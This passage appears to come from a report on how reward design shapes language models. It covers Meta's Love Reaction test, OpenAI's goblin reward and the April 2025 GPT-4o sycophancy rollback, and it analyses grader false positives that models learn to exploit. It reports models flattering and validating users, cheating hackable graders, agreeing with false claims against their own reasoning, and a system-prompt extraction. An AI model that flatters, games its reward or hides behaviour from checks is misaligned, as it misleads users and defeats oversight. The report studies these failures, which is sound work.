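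These results show what a policy can learn when it is trained mainly on the approval of simulated users. Companies usually combine approval with other signals. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, tested such a combination with real users at Meta and changed a single weight. Their feedback signal was a reward model trained on a million examples from the Meta AI chatbot to predict whether a user would give a response a heart emoji, called a Love Reaction.

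Han and colleagues trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. Helpfulness had a weight of 0.7 and safety 0.3 in all three, while the weight on predicted Love Reactions was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. Each reward model scored responses to its own set of prompts, so the weights balanced three training tasks instead of three scores for the same response. They then randomly assigned chatbot users to one version, with at least a million prompts for each version.

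| Weight on Love | Love Reactions | Helpfulness score | Responses containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | baseline | baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The models trained for Love Reactions were more cheerful, asked roughly half as many follow-up questions and tended to end conversations. Users often give a heart as they leave, and in the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. At a weight of 0.3, the model sometimes said goodbye in every turn to a user who had typed gibberish.

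Han and colleagues saw no reward hacking at a weight of 0.1, yet the share of responses with "bye" had already almost tripled. A person reading a sample of those responses would have found the word in only one of every 50. The gain in reactions at that weight is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1% to 19%. They did not report whether the models agreed more with users' false beliefs, so the test is evidence about tone and goodbyes more than about sycophancy in that narrow sense. It is still the closest public test of the kind of edit in the invented case, and a change of 0.1 in one weight changed the model's manner.

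In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained models to win over simulated customers, voters and social media users. A 6.3% gain in sales came with 14.0% more deceptive marketing, a 4.9% gain in vote share with 22.3% more disinformation, and a 7.5% gain in engagement with 188.6% more disinformation. Deception and disinformation increased even though the models were instructed to stay truthful.

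A reward signal that doesn't come from users can also favor agreeing with them. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with GRPO on scores from a language-model judge, and varied only the judge's rubric. For each of 20 values, such as supportiveness and empathy, they asked a language model to write one rubric that emphasized the value and one that suppressed it. They didn't mention sycophancy in the request, but the rubric for social harmony rewarded responses that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

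After 1,000 steps, models trained on the emphasizing rubrics agreed inappropriately with users on 39.9% of test prompts, compared with 36.9% for the suppressing rubrics. The gap grew from 0.3 points at step 10 to 1.1 at step 250 and 2.95 at the end. It was positive for all 20 values and largest for supportiveness, at 6 points. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had picked these values because they seemed likely to produce sycophancy, and 20 values chosen at random gave gaps in both directions. The effect is real but modest, and far smaller than the changes Williams and colleagues saw when they trained models directly on simulated approval.

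### Over-optimization

A reward model only approximates people's preferences, and a policy trained hard against it starts to exploit its errors, which researchers call over-optimization. In 2023 Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this using a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human judgment. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) summarizes their finding that as the policy moves away from the starting model, the gold score first rises with the square root of the KL divergence, then levels off or falls. Meanwhile, the score from the trained reward model can keep rising.

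To study how much additional data helps, Aouad and colleagues trained reward models on 600 to 300,000 comparisons labeled by a 70-billion-parameter gold model, then used them to pick the best of up to 8,192 responses. The highest achievable gold score grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. If gains followed that rule exactly, going from 30,000 to 300,000 comparisons would increase them by only about 11%. The KL divergence that a run can safely reach also grows slowly, with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. The researchers selected among finished responses and did not train a policy, so the figures for a full run could differ.

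In the studies that *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) reviews, larger reward models helped, while policy size made little difference in the one comparison of two sizes. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) notes that retraining the reward model on fresh human feedback slows over-optimization, though each round helps less than the last.

None of this would have prevented the goodbyes in Meta's test, because the reward model already predicted Love Reactions well. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, its average predicted score had a correlation of 0.95 with the actual rate of Love Reactions. But Love Reactions were a poor measure of whether a response was useful, and more data would only have made the reward model better at predicting them.

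### The goblin reward

In an investigation published in April 2026, OpenAI traced its models' goblin habit to a reward it had applied only under the system prompt for ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" personality. The prompt asked for a playful, enthusiastic mentor, and the reward was meant to encourage that style. The habit also spread to other prompts.

The first clear signs came in November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1. Users had complained that the model was overfamiliar, and OpenAI checked for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had noticed a few uses of "goblin" and "gremlin" asked OpenAI to include both words in the check. ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175% and its use of "gremlin" by 52%, which did not seem alarming at the time.

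The increase after GPT-5.4 was larger, and this time OpenAI looked at where the words appeared. The Nerdy personality accounted for 2.5% of all ChatGPT responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin". Mentions were therefore about 78 times as frequent per response with that personality as without it. Because the Nerdy prompt itself asked for playful language, this concentration alone could not show that training was responsible.

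OpenAI then used Codex, its coding agent, to compare training outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that did not. The Nerdy reward stood out because it scored the outputs with the creature words higher in 76.2% of the datasets in the audit. A reward unaffected by these words would do so in about half.

OpenAI did not say how much higher those scores were, what weight the signal had or how many datasets it checked. The percentage is consistent with as few as 21 datasets. OpenAI also did not publish the original change, so it is unclear whether the preference for creatures came from a few words in a rubric, a reward model's training data or something else. The case shows that a narrow reward can have wide effects, but nobody outside OpenAI can tell how large a diff caused them.

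The habit also appeared without the Nerdy prompt, although the reward applied only with it. As creature words became more common in training samples with the prompt, they increased by nearly the same proportion in samples without it. OpenAI concluded that the habit had transferred. A comparison run without the reward would have been stronger evidence, but OpenAI did not report one.

Experiments on small open models help explain when such a habit spreads. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained models on example answers that mentioned goblins, using a single system prompt, then tested them with that prompt and with others. After training under "You are a helpful assistant", one model mentioned goblins in 56% of responses with that prompt and in 39% with other prompts. Habits tended to spread less when the training prompt was further from the model's default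 character. After training under a playful mentor prompt, the goblin rate was 62 percentage points higher with that prompt than with others.

On that evidence, a habit learned under the Nerdy prompt should have been mostly confined to that prompt. But Zhao and colleagues also found that when a model had already learned the goblin habit with no system prompt, later goblin training under a specific prompt spread to almost all other prompts. Averaged over three such training prompts, the difference between the training prompt and the others fell from 63.5 points to 4.8.

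These experiments trained models to imitate example answers, and reinforcement learning may spread habits more easily. In one GRPO run, Zhao and colleagues trained a model on programming tasks with a grader that it could cheat. The model learned to cheat, and did so in about 50% of responses under the training prompt and 42–55% under three other prompts, including one that prohibited cheating.

OpenAI's later models were trained in a way similar to the one that spread habits in the imitation experiments. Developers reuse a model's outputs as example answers for further training, and OpenAI found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in the examples for GPT-5.5, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. A model that imitates such examples mentions these creatures more often, and those mentions can then enter the next set of examples even if nobody rewards them any longer.

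OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward signal and filtered creature words out of its training data. By then GPT-5.5 was already in training. It never launched with the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more than GPT-5.4 had. For Codex, OpenAI added an instruction to the prompt. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* quotes the instruction, which begins "Never talk about goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons" and makes an exception for creatures clearly relevant to the user's request.

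## The April 2025 GPT-4o update

OpenAI traced the goblin habit to a single reward signal, but it was less definite about what went wrong with the April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. It said that several changes, including a new reward signal based on users' ratings, had together probably made the model sycophantic. The update is a real case for testing the claim that a small change to reward code can redirect a model.

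### From rollout to rollback

OpenAI began releasing the update on April 24, 2025, and finished the next day. It expected a "fairly subtle" change and did not announce it in advance. Users complained right away. The New York Times investigation *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) describes a user who jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea. ChatGPT answered that it "has potential".

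Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) describes a more worrying reply. When a user reported stopping medication and hearing radio signals through the walls, ChatGPT said it was proud of the user "for speaking your truth so clearly and powerfully". OpenAI wrote that the model had gone beyond flattery to fueling anger and urging impulsive actions.

OpenAI watched early usage over the weekend and concluded by Sunday that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions ChatGPT receives before each conversation. On Monday, April 28, it began restoring an earlier version of the model, which took about 24 hours. Chief executive Sam Altman said in a Tuesday post quoted by Fortune that the rollback was complete for free users and would probably reach paying users later that day.

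The system prompt is the only part of the episode whose wording before and after the change is public, and that wording comes from an outsider. Goldman (2025), in *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up*, reports that a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have extracted both versions. The earlier version included an instruction to "try to match the user's vibe", while the later one included an instruction to "avoid ungrounded or sycophantic flattery". Aidan McLaughlin, a model designer at OpenAI, also said the update had launched with a system message that had unintended effects.

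A change of two or three sentences in the system prompt may therefore have contributed to the problem, but those sentences instructed the finished model and had no part in its reward. They are also unlikely to be the main cause, because OpenAI still went ahead with the full rollback after replacing them, and because system prompts affect a model's output less than changes in post-training do, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025).

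OpenAI described the restored version as more balanced, but Altman had complained that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that these included the restored version, a late-March release that employees called GG. OpenAI did not restore an earlier version because doing so would have lost GG's gains in math, science and coding.

### What OpenAI changed

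For each major update to GPT-4o, OpenAI tested many small training adjustments separately, merged them, and evaluated the resulting model. The April update included changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory (which lets ChatGPT draw on a user's earlier conversations) and fresher data, along with others that OpenAI did not name. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI's "early assessment" a week after the launch was that together they may have made the model more sycophantic.

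The feedback change added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that the changes together had "weakened the influence of our primary reward signal", which had been restraining sycophancy. As the invented example with two signals showed, the main signal can lose influence without anyone editing its weight. OpenAI also said that user feedback sometimes favors agreeable responses and had probably amplified the shift toward sycophancy. It had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence of a broad increase. It did not explain how fresher data could have contributed.

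It is unclear how new this use of thumbs ratings was. The developer Simon Willison was surprised that OpenAI seemed to be using them this way for the first time, after collecting them for a couple of years. But OpenAI's shorter first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, describes the ratings as something the company already used to teach its models, and attributes the sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback. Both accounts could be true if the ratings had previously entered training in another form, such as a filter on example answers, but OpenAI has not said whether they had.

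Other kinds of user approval had shaped GPT-4o long before April. A Wall Street Journal report, *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025), describes a method that employees called LUPO, for "local user preference optimization". ChatGPT showed users pairs of responses millions of times a day, and OpenAI trained the model on their choices. Early versions trained heavily this way barely improved on internal tests of science and reasoning, but did far better than expected on LM Arena, a website where the public votes between models. According to people who worked on the model, engineers kept relying on these signals even though some colleagues had warned that overusing them could make the model unsafe.

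If that report is right, the April update gave user approval more influence over a model that had already learned a good deal from it. This fits what Hill and Valentino-DeVries were told about OpenAI's internal investigation, in which the teams that examined the update concluded that they had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked.

### The checks before launch

For the April update, engineers made many versions of GPT-4o with slightly different training recipes. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI kept the few with the highest scores on intelligence and safety evaluations. The version it released was known internally as HH.

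The first check OpenAI describes is offline evaluation, which scores a model's answers to fixed sets of prompts on math, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness. The results "generally looked good", including those on behavior. But no evaluation in the launch process tracked sycophancy, even though OpenAI's Model Spec, its public guide to how its models should behave, includes a rule against it.

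In the second check, which OpenAI calls a "vibe check", experienced model designers talked with the model and judged how it felt to use. Some thought its behavior was slightly off. According to OpenAI, they were mostly concerned about tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during this testing. But in the Times account, a member of Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, said the team had found HH too eager to prolong conversations and to validate users with over-the-top language. Three employees said the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss the problem, which the reporters describe as sycophancy.

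In both accounts, testers had reservations, but the accounts differ on how specific the warning was. That affects how much blame falls on the people who overruled it, because managers could more easily dismiss a vague sense that something was off than a warning that the model was behaving in ways the company's own guide prohibited.

The safety evaluations mainly tested whether a malicious user could cause direct harm with the model's help, but also covered high-stakes questions on topics such as suicide and health. OpenAI had some tests for hallucination and deception, but used them more to track progress than to block a launch. It did not publish the April model's safety results. A flattering model could do well on the misuse tests because someone who wants praise for a bad plan is not trying to misuse the model.

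Finally, OpenAI gave the model to a small number of users in an A/B test, which compares how people respond to two versions. The company looked at thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, and the users seemed to like the new model. Four employees told the Times that HH stood out among the candidates because users preferred its responses and were more likely to return to it daily.

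The A/B test was a poor check on the new reward signal because both relied on user reactions. If flattery earned more thumbs-ups, it would raise the model's reward in training and then improve its results in the test. Similarly, in Meta's experiment with Love Reactions, users gave more reactions but helpfulness scores fell. Choosing among several candidates by user response also favors the most pleasing one, whatever the reward function contains.

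OpenAI then had to decide whether the testers' subjective doubts were enough reason to hold back a model that had done well in evaluations and an A/B test. It launched the model, and a week later described that decision as "the wrong call".

### The case as evidence

OpenAI published no diff, line count or reward weights. The passage in its account on why the "review process" missed the problem refers to evaluations of a finished model and does not mention code review. It is therefore unknown whether a colleague read the change to the reward code before training, or what that colleague could have seen. In a July 2025 Georgetown Law brief, four former US government technologists were still asking how OpenAI had approved the update and who had authorized it. The brief also states that OpenAI weighted user satisfaction more heavily, but the passages it quotes from OpenAI give no weights.

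OpenAI named the new reward signal as a likely contributor to the problem. The 2019 sign flip was a coding error, but OpenAI added this signal on purpose and expected it to help. A reviewer could have understood every line of the change and still approved it, because the risk was in how the policy would respond to the new reward. The staff warnings about user signals suggest that someone could have foreseen that response, though perhaps not from the code.

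The size of the code change is also unknown. Adding a new signal requires data, a way to turn ratings into scores (probably a trained reward model) and a weight. Only the weight is likely to fit on one line. The April diff could have been very short if OpenAI already had the rest from earlier work with user feedback, or hundreds of lines long if it did not.

OpenAI said that several changes "may have" combined to cause the problem. Suppose agreeable responses score 0.10 less than plain ones, and each of three changes raises their score by 0.04. Any two of the changes leave agreeable responses behind, but all three put them ahead by 0.02. Someone reviewing or testing each change separately would not see agreeable responses overtake plain ones. This kind of failure is plausible because OpenAI tests adjustments separately before merging them. However, OpenAI did not report any training runs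 with one change left out, which could show whether the feedback signal was enough by itself, as the internal findings described in the Times might suggest.

The lack of a sycophancy evaluation also played a part. Hill and Valentino-DeVries note that Anthropic had developed one in 2022 and that OpenAI was already working on its own. Ordinary users noticed the flattery within a day or two, so even a simple test would probably have detected it. But OpenAI would still have had to decide how much sycophancy was too much. A comparison with GG, an earlier version that was already sycophantic, would have shown a smaller increase than a comparison with an even older version.

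The launch decision is the best-documented failure. OpenAI and the Times agree that expert testers had concerns and that the company released the model because users responded well to it. Delaying the launch would have kept the model from the public, regardless of what caused its sycophancy. Schechner and colleagues report that OpenAI paid close attention to user numbers, with internal dashboards showing how much GPT-4o added to ChatGPT's daily audience.

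These explanations concern different stages and can all be correct. The record supports a limited version of the small-diff claim. A change to the reward probably contributed to a large change in behavior in an update that OpenAI expected to be subtle, and most of OpenAI's measurements did not detect the problem. No public evidence shows that a few lines were responsible, that the reward change would have been enough alone, or that a code reviewer approved it. GG was also sycophantic, so the problem began before the April update. Since March, Altman had been receiving puzzling emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had.

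### The promised reforms

OpenAI's main promise was to treat behavior problems, including problems with personality, as reasons to block a launch even when A/B tests looked good. It also promised to add sycophancy evaluations, give more weight to hands-on testing, sometimes let volunteers try a model early, and describe known limitations when announcing updates. In its first post, it said it would give more weight to long-term user satisfaction and let people choose among several default personalities. OpenAI did not promise in either post to stop using thumbs ratings as a reward or propose changing how it reviews reward code.

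OpenAI introduced the sycophancy evaluation with GPT-5 in August 2025. It scored responses to a fixed set of messages resembling real traffic, with lower scores meaning less sycophancy. The latest GPT-4o scored 0.145, the fast version of GPT-5 scored 0.052, and the version that reasons before answering scored 0.040. In early A/B tests, the fast version was sycophantic 69% less often than GPT-4o with free users and 75% less often with paying users.

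OpenAI had also used a sycophancy score as a reward signal in training GPT-5. This is a direct remedy, similar to the penalty on agreement that Shapira and colleagues derived, but it makes the test results harder to interpret. A model trained on such a score may learn to avoid only the sycophancy that the grader recognizes, and OpenAI did not say whether it used a different grader for the test. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, had raised a related concern in an interview with Goldman, saying that telling a model not to be sycophantic might instead teach it not to be sycophantic "when it'll be obvious".

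OpenAI did not report a sycophancy score for every later ChatGPT model. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3 Instant System Card* (2026), from March, and *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026), from May, do not include one, though both cover related problems. In simulated conversations designed to test for emotional reliance, 94.5% of GPT-5.1 Instant's responses complied with OpenAI's policies, compared with 99.2% for GPT-5.3 Instant. A model can do well on that test and still agree with false claims. For GPT-5.5 Instant, OpenAI also checked conversations during online experiments and found no increase in undesirable responses about self-harm, mental health or emotional reliance. These checks address a weakness of the April 2025 A/B test, which mostly measured whether people liked the model.

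OpenAI also changed how its model responds to people in distress. According to the company's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card*, an update on October 3, 2025, developed with more than 170 mental health experts, reduced responses that fell short of the company's standards by 65–80%.

OpenAI also delivered the selectable personalities. Fortune (2026) reports that users of OpenAI's newer models could choose a style such as "friendly" and adjust the chatbot's warmth. One of the optional personalities was Nerdy, whose reward signal led to the goblins, so another reward problem arose within a reform that followed the GPT-4o update.

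The promise about user feedback is harder to assess. OpenAI told the Journal that it had adjusted training to keep feedback signals from becoming too powerful. But in a December 2025 memo declaring a "code red" over competition from Google, Altman asked for "better use of user signals" and wrote that OpenAI should top rankings such as LM Arena. A spokeswoman said the company balanced user feedback with expert review and extensive testing. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that an October memo had already set a goal of raising daily active users 5% by the end of the year.

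Little is public about how OpenAI now weighs warnings before a launch. Schechner and colleagues report that in December 2025 executives overruled employees who wanted to delay GPT-5.2 to improve it, but do not say that those employees were worried about sycophancy. By September 2026, OpenAI had alignment evaluations that could block a model before wide internal use, according to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). It introduced these and other controls after a security incident and because of the model's hacking ability, so it is unclear whether they resulted from the 2025 promises.

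### Sycophancy in later models

Outside researchers have also found that GPT-5 is less sycophantic than GPT-4o. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) had another language model play users with conspiratorial, manic or pseudo-scientific ideas. They ran 56 conversations of 20 turns each, and two research assistants graded every response. The researchers counted instances of sycophancy, escalation, harmful advice and reinforcement of delusions, weighting each by its strength. By this measure, GPT-4o showed three times as much negative behavior per turn as GPT-5 in the ordinary ChatGPT interface, but GPT-5 was still sycophantic and rarely pushed back. OpenAI had withdrawn the April version of GPT-4o before GPT-5 existed, so the comparison does not show how sycophantic that version was.

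The results also depended on whether the researchers used ChatGPT or the API, the interface for software developers. GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much negative behavior through the API as in ChatGPT, while GPT-5 showed somewhat less. Testing only through the API would have made the improvement from GPT-4o to GPT-5 look about twice as large, or more. When Kirgis and colleagues retested the same API model two months later, its behavior had reversed, so a sycophancy score can become outdated even if the model's name stays the same.

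Short conversations can make models look more reliable than they are. *SPINE* (Tang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested four commercial models with a simulated user who defended a mistaken belief for up to 25 turns. Each conversation began with one of 100 questions containing a false factual assumption or one of 100 requests for advice based on a stereotype. A model failed if it asserted the user's belief as a general truth. The table shows how often the models had failed after five turns and after 25.

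| Model | False fact, 5 turns | False fact, 25 turns | Stereotype, 5 turns | Stereotype, 25 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25% | 65% | 0% | 20% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42% | 74% | 9% | 21% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50% | 92% | 30% | 55% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51% | 97% | 41% | 62% |

GPT-5.6 Terra gave in on none of the stereotypes in the first five turns but on a fifth of them by turn 25, so a five-turn test would have missed these failures. The figures for false facts include the 2–8% of questions on which a model did not give the correct position in its first reply. Claude Sonnet 5 was both a tested model and the judge, which could have biased its own results. A human who checked 100 of the judge's verdicts agreed with 88. Few real users would argue the same point for 25 turns, so these results measure behavior under pressure, not how often the models give in during normal use.

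Measured rates of sycophancy in real conversations vary by topic. In a 2026 study of people asking Claude for personal guidance, quoted by Willison, Anthropic found sycophantic behavior in 38% of conversations about spirituality and 25% of those about relationships, and described these two topics as exceptions.

Models often give in to users even when they still have the right answer. Tang and colleagues examined the reasoning of models that make it available and found the correct position in 50–89% of the turns where those models gave in. In one conversation, the simulated user insisted that traffic lights detect cars with weight sensors in the road. Until turn 12, DeepSeek V4 Pro correctly maintained that the sensors detect metal. It then agreed with the user. In its reasoning it had called agreement a lie and planned to add a correction, but its reply did not include one.

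## Graders that reward the wrong answers

The thumbs ratings behind the GPT-4o update measured whether users liked a response, so they could reward flattery. Many training runs use graders that check whether an output is correct, but these make mistakes too. A false positive is a wrong or unwanted output that the grader rewards, and a false negative is a correct output that it rejects. Some graders that make frequent errors barely affect the finished model, while others that rarely err at the start of a run leave the model almost unable to do its task.

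### How one line creates a false positive

An answer checker that required an exact match would reject 0.5 when the stored answer is 1/2, so checkers usually allow some variation. A checker for numerical answers might contain a line like this:

```python
return abs(answer - expected) <= 1e-4 * abs(expected)
```

The permitted error grows with the stored answer. If the stored answer is 500, the checker permits an error of 0.05 and rejects 501. If it is 20,000, the checker permits an error of 2 and accepts 20,001. In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) found this fault in one of four answer checkers. That checker accepted every answer that was off by one when the stored answer was 10,000 or more, and none when it was smaller. A developer who tested the line only on small numbers would have missed the fault.

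Answer checkers more often reject correct answers than accept wrong ones. Xin rewrote stored answers without changing their mathematical meaning, and the four checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewrites. A period or line break at the end of an answer often caused a rejection.

Suppose a test suite checks a function that should return the largest number in a list, and someone deletes a test that looks redundant:

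```diff
  assert largest([2, 5, 9]) == 9
- assert largest([9, 5, 2]) == 9
```

A function that returns the last item in the list now passes. Gaps like this are common in published test suites. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, describes an audit of SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of real software problems. For 28.5% of the sampled problems, an automated attacker found a wrong solution that passed the tests. Adding tests can cause the opposite error, where the grader rejects correct solutions. When language models wrote extra tests to close these gaps, 61.9% of the new tests were defective and rejected the reference solution.

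If an editor shortens the criterion "gives the correct dose" to "gives a dose" in a model grader's rubric, any dose passes. Model graders can also fail when the rubric is sound. Gupta and Joshi report that Llama-3-70B marked outputs containing only a punctuation mark or a stock opening phrase as correct about 81% of the time on average, and GPT-4o did so about 15% of the time. When researchers trained a policy against a grader with this weakness, 94% of the policy's outputs became just the words "Thought Process:".

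### Random errors and the sign of J

The simplest errors to analyze are random ones. A grader with random errors accepts each correct output with one fixed probability, the true-positive rate (TPR), and each wrong output with another, the false-positive rate (FPR). Nothing else about the output matters. Rad and colleagues show that the direction of training then depends on the difference between the two rates:

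J = TPR − FPR

A perfect grader has a J of 1, and a grader that tosses a coin has a J of 0. J is negative if the grader rewards wrong outputs more often than correct ones.

Suppose a share p of the policy's outputs for some prompt are wrong, and the grader gives each output a reward of 1 or 0. The average reward is:

(1 − p) × TPR + p × FPR = TPR − p × J

Subtracting this from the average reward of each kind of output gives its average advantage, before any division by the group's standard deviation:

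correct outputs: TPR − (TPR − p × J) = p × J

wrong outputs: FPR − (TPR − p × J) = −(1 − p) × J

Training reinforces correct outputs and discourages wrong ones when J is positive, and does the reverse when J is negative. Dividing by the standard deviation, s, as GRPO does, cannot change this because s is positive.

To find how fast p changes, Rad and colleagues treat the policy as choosing between a wrong and a correct output, with a single adjustable number z that sets p = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−z)). Raising z slightly increases the logarithm of p at a rate of 1 − p and decreases the logarithm of 1 − p at a rate of p. The average push on z weights each of these effects by how often that output occurs and by its advantage. Since the two advantages differ by J ÷ s, the push comes to −p × (1 − p) × J ÷ s. Each unit of change in z changes p by p × (1 − p), so:

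rate of change of p = −η × (J ÷ s) × p² × (1 − p)²

Here η is the learning rate, which sets the size of each update. When p is between 0 and 1, every factor except J is positive, so wrong outputs become rarer if J is positive and more common if J is negative.

Rad and colleagues tested the prediction by training Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, to write Python programs. They ran each program against tests, then randomly changed some verdicts to set the TPR and FPR. Before training, the model solved about 12.8% of validation problems. The last column of the table shows its accuracy after 1,410 steps, averaged over five runs. The advantages are calculated for a prompt on which 60% of outputs are wrong, without dividing by s.

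| Correct outputs accepted | Wrong outputs accepted | J | Advantage if correct | Advantage if wrong | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 1.0 | +0.60 | −0.40 | 20.8% |
| 90% | 20% | 0.7 | +0.42 | −0.28 | 18.6% |
| 30% | 0% | 0.3 | +0.18 | −0.12 | 16.0% |
| 100% | 70% | 0.3 | +0.18 | −0.12 | 14.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 13.4% |
| 50% | 60% | −0.1 | −0.06 | +0.04 | 0.16% |

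The model improved nearly three-quarters as much with a J of 0.7 as with a perfect grader. With a J of −0.1, it lost almost all of its ability to solve the problems, although the grader favored wrong programs only slightly. The two rows with a J of 0.3 suggest that false positives harm training somewhat more than false negatives.

A grader that accepts every correct output cannot have a negative J, however many wrong outputs it accepts. Randomly accepting some wrong outputs therefore slows training but does not reverse it. Training reverses only if the grader also rejects many correct outputs, which can happen if a programmer changes `==` to `!=` in an answer checker. J then falls from 1 to −1, as in OpenAI's 2019 sign flip.

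In theory, any positive J leads to the same final accuracy as a perfect grader, and noise only slows training. The runs were too short to confirm this. With a KL penalty, a weaker signal also leaves the policy closer to the starting model, so random errors can lower final accuracy.

Other experiments mostly support the claim that models tolerate random errors. Gupta and Joshi describe one in which researchers reversed the rewards on 40% of the training questions. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model still improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on a mathematics benchmark, compared with 75.9% when the rewards were accurate. But in the same study, a Llama model of similar size collapsed when 30% of the rewards were reversed. That error rate corresponds to a J of 0.4, at which the formula predicts only slower learning, so a positive J does not guarantee success with every model.

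### Rewarding a single word

The off-by-one fault and the weak test for `largest` cause systematic errors. The grader makes the same mistake every time a certain kind of output appears, and a policy can learn to produce that kind of output. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) compared systematic errors with random ones on a task where they could always check the true answer.

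The experiments trained two open models, Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B, on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. Training ran for up to 500 steps, each with 64 new questions and four rollouts per question. The grader was accurate in some runs and made random errors in others. In a third group of runs, it followed an additional rule that accepted certain wrong answers. One rule accepted any answer within 10% of the true one. Two others accepted any output that contained a particular word, "Certainly" for one rule and "python" for the other, whether or not the answer was right.

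After training, they tested each model on 500 new questions with an accurate grader.

| Grader during training | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| Accurate | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts a random 50% of wrong answers | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects a random 50% of correct answers | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any output with "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
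| Accepts any output with "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Random errors did limited damage even when the grader accepted half of all wrong answers. With the "Certainly" rule, accuracy rose and then plateaued well below the level reached with the accurate grader. The "python" rule led to a collapse. The pattern was the same across three random seeds and in a shorter run with a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model.

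J does not predict the collapse. Both word rules accept every correct answer, so J can never be negative. But the formula assumes that all wrong answers are equally likely to be rewarded, and here a wrong answer with the word always earns 1. Early in training, a rollout without the word earns only about 0.2 on average, because about a fifth of the answers are right. The model can therefore raise its reward much more easily by using the word than by getting better at arithmetic.

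The two words led to different outcomes because the models associated them with different ways of answering. Models trained with the "Certainly" rule began with that word and then worked through the sum as usual. Once nearly every output contained it, nearly every output earned full reward, which left little to learn from. Models trained with the "python" rule wrote a short program and, because they couldn't run it, invented its output. The rule therefore reinforced a method that produced wrong answers. In one example, the model reported about −33.05 for the sum above, whose answer is 79.637.

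Egashira and colleagues measured this association with "conditional advantage", which is the average advantage, under an accurate grader, of outputs that contain a given phrase. It is positive if these outputs tend to be better than the model's other outputs. They then trained OLMo3-7B separately for each of 51 three-token phrases, each appearing in 5–15% of the model's initial outputs.

Common phrases with a negative conditional advantage tended to cause collapses, while common phrases with a positive one tended to cause plateaus. Less common phrases with a negative conditional advantage usually disappeared from the model's outputs before it could exploit them. For example, "reason step by" and "let me verify" had almost the same conditional advantage, −0.13 and −0.14. "Reason step by" appeared in 12.8% of initial outputs, and the model trained on it ended up repeating its instructions,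 with an accuracy of about 2%. "Let me verify" appeared in 5.9%, and the model trained on it reached 89% accuracy.

The overall error rate at the start of a run would not have revealed these differences. In another test, Egashira and colleagues took a rule that accepted answers close to the true one and halved its range, so that it accepted only answers on one side. The narrower rule accepted fewer wrong answers at first but led to worse results, especially for OLMo. The models may have learned to aim consistently too high or too low.

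The starting model also matters, because a rule that is harmless for one model can damage another. The "python" rule had no effect on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which had already learned to follow instructions and never wrote the word during training. But this model did worse than the others when the grader accepted nearly correct answers. It collapsed at every tolerance the researchers tried except 0.0001, the tolerance in Xin's faulty checker, where it plateaued.

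The word rules also do less harm when they accept wrong answers only some of the time. When the "python" rule accepted a wrong answer 80% of the time, training slowed greatly but did not fully collapse. Qwen's accuracy fell at first, then began to recover after about 100 steps. At 50%, neither model exploited the rule, and training was only slightly slower than with an accurate grader. One likely reason is that a correct answer then earns clearly more reward on average than a wrong one containing the word. A phrase that fools a model grader half the time may therefore do much less harm than one that fools it every time.

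Systematic false negatives did far less damage than systematic false positives. In the most extreme test, the grader rejected every answer written in English. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo learned to insert repetitive words that confused the language-detection software. Both then improved at arithmetic, though later than usual.

### Weak test suites

Egashira and colleagues planted their errors. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) tested how the unintended errors in published test suites affect training, and registered the main hypotheses and methods in advance. The experiment used MBPP, a collection of short Python problems with about three tests each, and an extended version that adds about 105 tests per problem.

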